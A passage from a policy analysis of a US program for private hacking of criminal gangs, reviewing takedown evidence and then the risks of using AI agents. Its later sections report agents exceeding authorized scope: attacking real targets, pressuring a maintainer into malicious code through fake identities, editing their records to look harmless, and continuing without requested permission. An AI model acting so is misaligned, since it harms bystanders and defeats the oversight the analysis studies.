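| Police seize Webstresser, a large booter, April 2018 | Down 21% | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | Down 32% | 10 weeks |
| FBI seizes 49 domains, December 2022 | Down 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| FBI seizes 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear change | None |

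Even the 20–40% estimate may be too high, because attacks sometimes fall around Christmas without a takedown. Two of the four datasets showed a significant drop in December 2021, when there was no comparable takedown, so Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound. A 30% drop that lasted six weeks would prevent about 3.5% of a year's attacks.

Of the 48 booters whose domains police seized in the first wave, 25 returned, half of those within 19 hours. All 11 from the second wave returned. Nine booters lost their domains both times, and after the second seizure they typically needed only an hour to get a newly bought domain working. The revived sites attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than the originals, so the seizures did hurt the owners. But new booters opened, and the two largest, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves.

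The takedowns still had some value. Nearly half of the booters in the first wave never returned, and users of hacking forums became more afraid of arrest. In *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a post on their security blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge researchers argue that it would be a success if only committed criminals still bothered to use booters. A few weeks with fewer attacks can also be valuable if they come when attacks usually peak, which is why police often act just before the school holidays.

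The cheapest measures did at least as well as the seizures. HackForums closed its booter section after an FBI agent called the owner, and attacks stayed down for 13 weeks. Police had arrested the operators of a major booter the month before, which may explain part of the drop. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept rising. This is fairly strong evidence that the advertisements worked, because a worldwide change in the market should have affected both countries. The advertisements cost a few thousand pounds, but Vu and colleagues note that their effect disappeared soon after the campaign ended.

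Booters differ substantially from the program's likely targets. A warning that might frighten a teenager who pays $20 to annoy a rival will not frighten a professional extortionist in Moscow. Investment scammers may respond differently from both, and there seems to be no comparable study of what happens after someone disrupts a scam compound's computers.

### TrickBot

The 2020 campaign against TrickBot is closer to what the program would do. TrickBot was a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely, and ransomware gangs used it to get into victims' systems. In September, US Cyber Command corrupted configuration files on the botnet's control servers, according to IBM's *Trickbot rising*. In October, Microsoft separately used a court order to disable servers in the United States and worked with hosting companies to reach others abroad.

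Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that the company first identified 69 servers and disabled 62. The criminals then tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft disabled 58, for a total of 120 out of 128 by 18 October. It went back to court for new orders as the replacements appeared. In some cases it found a new server, worked out the legal basis for action and got the server shut down in less than three hours.

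An outside estimate from Alex Holden, whose security company tracked TrickBot, was less favorable. He told CyberScoop that the part he could see was still infecting hundreds of computers a day, down from thousands before the operations. That is still a large reduction, and Microsoft aimed only to keep the gang busy until the US election in November. Because the two operations came so close together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

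The TrickBot gang moved its infrastructure and kept operating. It later helped revive the Emotet botnet, which police had taken down in January 2021, according to SecurityWeek. The Conti ransomware gang, which relied heavily on TrickBot and shared some of its leaders, extorted more than $100 million in 2021, according to an estimate in Krebs on Security.

In a later press release, *Multiple Foreign Nationals Charged in Connection with Trickbot Malware and Conti Ransomware*, the US Justice Department said TrickBot was "taken down in 2022". But researchers quoted in CyberScoop's *TrickBot malware suddenly got quiet, researchers say* thought its operators had mostly stopped using it because they preferred other tools. Its control servers were still running at the time. An agency that counted the end of TrickBot as a success for the 2020 operations would be taking credit for what looks like the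 criminals' own decision to switch tools.

Christiaan Beek, a researcher at the antivirus company McAfee, told CyberScoop that the most successful botnet takedowns combined a technical attack with arrests. For example, Spanish police arrested the alleged operator of the Kelihos spam botnet in 2017, and it had not reappeared by late 2020. TrickBot's leaders, by contrast, were in Russia, where the authorities protected Conti from prosecution as long as it left Russian organizations alone.

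### LockBit

LockBit was the biggest ransomware gang in the world when police moved against it. The affiliates who used its software paid it 20% of each ransom. *Operation Cronos*, the National Crime Agency's account of the campaign, attributes a quarter of ransomware attacks in the previous year to LockBit.

On 20 February 2024, police from several countries seized 34 servers from the ransomware gang LockBit, along with about 1,000 decryption keys that victims could use to recover their files. They arrested two affiliates and took over LockBit's website to publish what they had learned about the gang. In May they named its alleged leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and their governments imposed sanctions on him. LockBit resurfaced within a week of the February raid, but its business took much longer to recover.

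Someone hacked LockBit in 2025 and leaked a database covering just over four months of its work. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas* (Gray, Manatova and colleagues, 2025) checked the leak against Bitcoin's public record of transactions and found 18 victims who had paid a total of about $2.5 million, of which $2.1 million came from a single victim. Most of the affiliates had earned nothing.

The study's best-known result is that the share of attacks ending in payment fell from 54% to 11.5%, but this comparison is unsound because the first figure counts affiliates and the second counts attacks. The 54% comes from numbers published by the National Crime Agency, in which 80 of the 148 affiliates who had prepared an attack had received a ransom. The 11.5% is 18 paying victims out of 156 attacks. If both figures count affiliates, the share who got paid fell from 54% to 19% (10 out of 54), and the second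 group had only four months in which to succeed. Payments to LockBit's known wallets also dropped sharply after the takedown, so the gang was probably much weaker, but the data cannot show that its attacks had become almost five times less likely to end in payment.

LockBit has since partly recovered. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) counts 163 victims on the gang's leak site in the first quarter of 2026, the fourth most of any gang, although some of those claims could be recycled or invented. About 21% of the listed victims were American, down from more than half before the takedown. Check Point suspects that LockBit is avoiding countries that pursue it aggressively. That would be a success for a US program, but less so for Italy and Brazil, where LockBit now finds more of its victims.

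Ransomware as a whole kept growing. Gangs listed 977 victims in the first quarter of 2024, when police raided LockBit, and 2,122 in the first quarter of 2026. Check Point Research describes a recurring pattern in which police break up one gang and surviving gangs recruit its affiliates. If that is right, counting only the targeted gang's victims will exaggerate the benefit of breaking it up.

### Takedowns since 2025

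The May 2025 seizure of domains used by LummaC2, a password-stealing program, does not seem to have had a lasting effect. By July, the security company Trend Micro was reporting that the number of accounts LummaC2 targeted had returned to its usual level. In August 2025, the US government took down RapperBot, a botnet that launched large denial-of-service attacks. Police went after booters again in April 2026 and seized another 53 domains, according to The Hacker News (2026).

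Polish police arrested four booter administrators, several of whom had run sites seized in earlier operations, according to the US Justice Department's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown*. The seizures had not put these administrators out of business, although the earlier investigations may have helped police find them.

Independent researchers have not yet studied the newest operations in the way they studied the older booter takedowns. On the day of an operation, agencies usually announce how many domains or servers they have seized, before anyone can know how many the criminals will replace.

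### Are ransom payments falling?

Ransom payments should be a better measure than server counts, because the gangs want money. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found about $820 million in ransom payments in 2025. This may not be a real fall from 2024, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* treats it as one, because Chainalysis always finds more payments later. According to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, the 2024 total grew from $813 million to $892 million, and Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million. The first estimate for 2025 was about 1% higher than the first estimate for 2024.

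The share of victims who pay has fallen more clearly, from 78.9% in 2022 to 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures reported in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The median payment rose by 368% to nearly $60,000, which helps explain why the gangs' total income barely changed. Gangs also claimed 50% more attacks in 2025. If some of those claims were false, the true payment rate would be higher than reported.

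Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to ransomware, found a much smaller decline than Chainalysis did. ThaiCERT's *New data shows organisations worldwide are refusing to pay ransomware demands* (2025) reports Coveware's finding that 23% of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 28% in early 2024. The two companies' results probably differ because they count different groups of victims. Someone who wanted to show that a takedown had worked could choose whichever data better supported that claim.

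The payment rate was already falling before the LockBit takedown in February 2024, so the takedown can't explain the whole decline. Chainalysis attributes the decline to several causes, including police action, better responses by victims and closer attention from regulators. Coveware mainly credits stronger defenses. A company with good backups has less reason to pay for its files, regardless of any police action against the gang.

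The timing of takedowns can also make them look more effective than they are. Police tend to target a gang when it is unusually active, and a gang that has just had its best year will often have a worse one next, even without a takedown. To show that a takedown caused a decline, researchers need a reasonable estimate of what would have happened without it. For the British advertising campaign, they could use American attacks as a comparison. They had no similar comparison for the LockBit takedown, because LockBit's affiliates could move to any other gang, which left no similar group unaffected.

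### Harm to bystanders

Even careful companies acting under court orders have harmed innocent people. In June 2014, Microsoft persuaded a federal judge to give it control of domains belonging to No-IP, a legitimate service that lets people reach a home computer or security camera at a fixed web address. Criminals were using some of those addresses to control malware. Microsoft planned to block the criminals and let all other traffic through, but its system failed, and No-IP said millions of innocent users lost service. Microsoft returned the domains within days and later accepted in a settlement that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals.

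The judge had heard only from Microsoft before issuing the order. No-IP said Microsoft had never contacted it about the problem, although No-IP had staff who dealt with abuse and could have blocked the addresses. The August memorandum does not require a company to ask an innocent host for help first. The executive directors could add that step to the procedures for any host that is likely to cooperate, which would probably prevent this kind of mistake.

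Criminals may also retaliate against people who had no part in the operation. After police seized Webstresser in 2018, attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146% and stayed high for four weeks. This increase was not visible in the worldwide total. Collier and colleagues presume that the attacks were reprisals against the Dutch police, who had led the operation, but their data does not show how many hit the police rather than other people.

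### What companies could add

Companies could help most with speed, scale and information. Microsoft had studied TrickBot for years before acting against it, and one hosting company shut down a server within six minutes of hearing from Microsoft. CSIS thinks companies could bring similar speed and scale to operations against ransomware gangs, online fraudsters and scam compounds. Even modest operations against gangs that nobody else is pursuing might prevent a lot of crime.

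The ability to reach servers abroad could become more useful if criminals keep moving away from American companies. When police seized the first wave of booters in 2022, 88% of the domains were registered in the United States, compared with 69% in the second wave. The second wave was small, but the change suggests that some owners had moved their domains to avoid American seizures.

Hacking a server does not stop its owner from renting another, so the benefit depends heavily on how quickly the directors approve each new target. Suppose a gang needs 19 hours to replace a server, as the typical returning booter did in 2022. If the company can find and disable each replacement three hours after it appears, the gang will be online for 3 of every 22 hours, or about 14% of the time. If approval takes three days, that rises to 72 of every 91 hours, or 79%. Microsoft could work at close to the faster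 pace because hosting companies trusted it. A program that requires deconfliction and written approval from two officials may be closer to the slower pace, unless each approval also covers a gang's future servers.

Companies also have no power to arrest anyone. They could identify a suspect or find evidence for prosecutors, which might be more useful in the long run than wiping a server, but would not help much while the suspect stayed in Russia. Private efforts without the police have had similar trouble. Vu and colleagues mention a group of technology companies that tried to force a hate and harassment forum offline in late 2022. The companies acted quickly and competently, but the forum recovered after a few months.

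The LockBit case suggests that secretly copying a gang's decryption keys would be a better use of private hacking than taking down its servers. Police damaged LockBit partly by exposing its leader and showing affiliates that it could not keep their secrets. The affiliates also depended on LockBit's administrator to supply the decryption tool after a victim paid. If a company copied a gang's keys and gave them to victims, those victims would have much less reason to pay, and the gang could not undo the damage by renting a new server. The gang could still threaten to publish any data it had stolen.

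### A pilot on criminals' wallets

CSIS recommends starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets, an idea cyber specialists had already suggested. It does not describe how the pilot would work. Usually, anyone with a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can move the money in it. A participating company might find the key on a gang's computer and, with the directors' approval, transfer the money to a government-controlled wallet. A court could then decide who should get it.

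Wallets have some advantages as a first target. Taking money from one does not knock a school's website offline, although a mistake about its owner could still cost an innocent person their savings. Most transactions are also public, so outsiders could check some of the government's claims. Officials could record how much money the company recovered, how much went back to victims, what the operation cost, and how often the company seized the wrong wallet.

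Those figures would show whether the program could recover money, but not whether it reduced crime, because a gang might make up its losses by robbing more people. To find out, officials could draw up a list of 40 suitable gangs, let the other agencies remove any they were already investigating, and choose half of the remainder by lottery. The company would go after that half first and leave the others alone for six months. If the first group then earned less and attacked fewer people than the second, the seizures would be the most likely reason. Delaying action against some gangs would be uncomfortable, but a new program could not pursue all of them at once.

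Income alone would be an unreliable measure with so few gangs. One victim paid 86% of the ransom money that researchers found in LockBit's leaked records, and a single payment like that could make a failed pilot look successful, or the reverse. Officials should therefore also count the victims who paid and the complaints to the FBI.

The company would have to act quickly. LockBit's affiliates usually passed on the gang's share within a day of receiving a ransom, so the directors might need to approve a seizure before the victim paid. Gangs could also switch to a currency that is harder to trace, such as Monero, which LockBit's system for charging new affiliates already used for 37% of its payment addresses. If the seizures pushed more gangs into Monero, their visible income in Bitcoin would fall even if they stole as much as before.

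The pilot should also run longer than the gangs take to adapt. Six weeks after the first wave of booter seizures, attacks were back to their earlier level, so an evaluation that ended after the first month would have reported a success.

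## What changes when AI carries out the operation?

A participating company that wanted to disable servers faster than a gang could replace them would probably use AI. In the White House memorandum's only sentence on automation, Trump told the NCC to "utilize automation to streamline Program elements wherever appropriate". He did not mention AI agents, which take a series of actions by themselves to reach a goal, so the public text neither allows nor forbids a company to let an agent do the hacking.

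The sentence seems to be about the NCC's own work. Software could check an operations package for missing information, search other agencies' records for conflicts, or flag a server that is in the United States. The directors would still have to do their own review, but it could become a formality. If companies submitted 200 packages a week, a director who worked 50 hours would have 15 minutes for each. The director would be tempted to read an AI summary and sign, and might miss whatever the summary left out.

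### What AI can already do

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them without human help. In April 2026 it reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). That network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

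Nobody was defending the simulated network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders may matter less for the program than for an attack on a bank, because many gangs probably do not have staff watching their rented servers around the clock. The evidence also extends beyond simulations. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

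AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. A participating company would probably need a similar version, since the safeguards exist to block attacks. It would have to get one from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The leading developers could therefore strongly influence which companies got the best tools.

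US Cyber Command increased its budget request for AI in cyber operations from $5 million in fiscal year 2026 to $138 million in fiscal year 2027, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). The command argued in its budget documents that it needed to respond to threats "faster than human operators alone can achieve". The requests also cover sorting data and spotting malicious activity, so they do not show how much would go to attacks. One command official told Matishak that everyone was "doing their own 'home brew' thing", which suggests that the program for private companies has no settled military model to copy.

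### An approval written before the agent starts

The directors approve an operation in advance, but an AI agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one. Human hackers also improvise, but they can stop and call their supervisor when they come across an unexpected server. An agent may have entered the server, copied its files and moved on before anyone reads the log.

In the hypothetical leak-site case, the company had to stop when it found itself on a second server, in Virginia. An AI agent with instructions to delete the clinics' stolen records might find the password to that server and delete the copies there as well. The clinics would welcome this, but the directors had approved an operation only against the leak site.

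Trump required written approval "before action may be taken" but didn't specify whether "action" means the whole operation or each step. The agent would lose most of its speed if the directors had to approve each step, but if they approved the whole operation, they would be signing without knowing what the agent would do. The procedures must also ensure the government's "complete oversight and control" of each company's performance, which is hard to do when an agent works overnight with nobody watching.

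Crowell & Moring predict that autonomous tools "will quickly outpace human oversight". They warn that an agent could exceed its approved limits and, "at machine speed", cost the company its bond or expose it to lawsuits. Chertoff argues that an agent that bypasses its limits or human oversight is, by definition, operating outside government supervision. That could be very expensive for the company, because its main legal defenses depend on having acted under federal direction.

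Chertoff's argument is strongest when an agent enters a computer that the approval did not cover. It is weaker if the directors knew the company would use an agent and deliberately left the method open, because the company could say the government had authorized the agent to choose. But under *Hencely*, the company could still be responsible for most of what the agent decided, even with such a broad approval. It is also unclear how a court would apply the CFAA's requirement of intentional access when software picked the computer.

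Officials have already started to hold a company responsible for its agents' behavior. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models were responsible for a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI company. The next month, State attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI in a letter that it may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, and asked it to preserve its records. The letter contains only allegations, but it suggests that a company could not avoid an investigation by blaming its agent.

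### Agents that exceeded their limits in 2026

The closest parallel to the program is a test that went wrong at AISI in July. AISI authorized AI agents to attack certain simulated networks in a hacking exercise. In 10 of 122 runs, agents also acted against real people or organizations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

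Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs. AISI ran it 43 times, so it exceeded its limits about 21% of the time. That rate is a poor forecast for the program, because some runs had faulty instructions and some agents reused accounts left behind by an earlier agent. AISI also cautions that, unlike the public versions, the models it tested had open internet access and disabled cyber filters. But a company hacking criminals for the government would probably need open access and disabled filters too.

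Written limits did not prevent the problem. OpenAI (2026) says the agents' instructions identified the target networks and named several out-of-scope systems. AISI considers it a possible cause that it had not explained how the agents could and could not use the internet. An operations package could easily have a similar gap.

The agents' behavior began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI contained it within about an hour. Under the August memorandum, a company's duty to stop begins when it discovers that it has exceeded its limits. A company that monitored its agents badly could let one exceed those limits for days before the duty applied.

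OpenAI also described an agent that attacked the wrong target. Irregular, a security testing company, set up an exercise against a fictional organization and told the models they had no internet access. A configuration error had left them connected, and one model broke into a real website that happened to share the fictional target's name. An agent in the program could make a similar mistake if a server's address passed from a gang to an innocent business after the directors approved the operation.

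Some agents have overstepped on tasks unrelated to hacking. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had interacted in unexpected ways with Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data. OpenAI said the agents accessed only public information and that most of the activity it had reviewed so far involved routine research.

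The research lab Transluce found more aggressive behavior, described in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). On 17 June, agents that were apparently looking up school statistics made more than 200,000 requests to an Education Department website and tried a basic hacking technique, which failed. The agents appeared to come from OpenAI, which said it was reviewing Transluce's findings. The department found no effect on its website or databases.

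If the agents made those requests over a full day, they averaged more than two per second, far too many for a supervisor to read. Transluce told the department about the hacking attempt on 25 September, more than three months after it happened.

Newer models may still exceed their authorization. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time in its testing, compared with 0% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra conducted unauthorized attacks more often than Sol. The tests probably used different scenarios, so a perfect score on one of them is weak evidence that a model will stay within its limits elsewhere. Socket also reports that in outside tests Astra sometimes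 asked for permission and then continued without receiving it, which is especially worrying for a program that depends on official approval.

### The case for using agents anyway

Criminals also use AI, and they don't need written approval. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (NTD, 2026) reports that OpenAI has banned accounts linked to romance scammers, among others. Gangs can also download open-weight models and run them without a developer monitoring their use. *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (The Decoder) reports that two such models matched the best closed models from four to five months earlier on a set of 70 hacking tasks. At the start of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI, which ran the tests, cautions that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will match more recent jumps in ability.

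This is a good argument for using AI against the gangs, but a weaker one for letting AI hack them unsupervised. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that malicious users typically combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts. A scammer can use AI to write more convincing messages without hacking anyone. A company could respond by using AI to read victims' reports, trace payments and find accounts belonging to the same gang. Much of that work would not require entering anyone else's computer.

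Speed is a better reason to use agents for the hacking itself. Some booters returned within hours of a police seizure, and a human team might still be studying the new server when the gang moved again. An agent could start immediately. But if deconfliction and approval took three days and the hacking took two, an agent that did the hacking in five hours would cut the total only from five days to a little over three. The NCC could save more time by using AI in its checks, provided that the directors still examined the difficult cases themselves.

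People would also need software to supervise an agent that acts faster than they can read. After the incident, AISI reviewed its 122 runs using both automated scanning and expert analysis. A program that monitored an agent during an operation could cut the agent's connection within seconds, but might miss a harmful action or interrupt a legitimate one.

### What the procedures could require

The memorandum already includes some general safeguards. The table compares them with others that the directors could add for AI.

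| Safeguard | What it would do | In the public memorandum? |
|---|---|---|
| Written approval of each package | Let officials reject a bad plan | Yes |
| Duty to stop and report | Limit the damage after a mistake | Yes, once the company discovers it |
| Network limits outside the agent's control | Keep the agent away from unapproved computers | No |
| Live monitoring and a way to cut the connection | Catch a mistake while it is happening | Not specifically |
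| Human approval before deleting data or entering another computer | Prevent the agent from making the riskiest choices | No |
| Logs that the agent cannot alter | Show what happened and who approved it | Reporting required, but no particular kind of log |
| Tests of each model before use | Find models that ignore their limits | No, only standards for companies and their staff |

As of early December 2026, the administration does not appear to have published any safeguards specific to AI agents. The operating procedures may contain some, but outsiders cannot tell. AISI is adding network limits and live monitoring to its hacking tests. OpenAI has promised to review how it and its outside testers agree on scope, isolate models, handle passwords, monitor tests and decide when to stop. The directors could adopt much of this without waiting for Congress.

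Network limits would work best when a gang had a server to itself. On the shared server in the leak-site case, a rule that let the agent reach the gang's website could also let it reach the school's. AISI can isolate a simulated network, but a company has no such control over a criminal's server. For shared systems, the directors could require a person to carry out any deletion while letting an agent collect information.

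The company's systems should also enforce the requirement for human approval. The company could withhold the passwords or tools the agent needs for the next step until a supervisor releases them. Instructing the agent to ask first would not be enough if the model sometimes asks for approval and then proceeds without it.

The directors would need to repeat their tests often. AISI has found that a later version of the same model can perform noticeably better, even without a new release. A model compromised AISI's hardest test network only eight months after AISI reported the first success on a much easier one. By its yearly evaluation, a company could be using a far more capable agent than the one it had when officials accepted it into the program.
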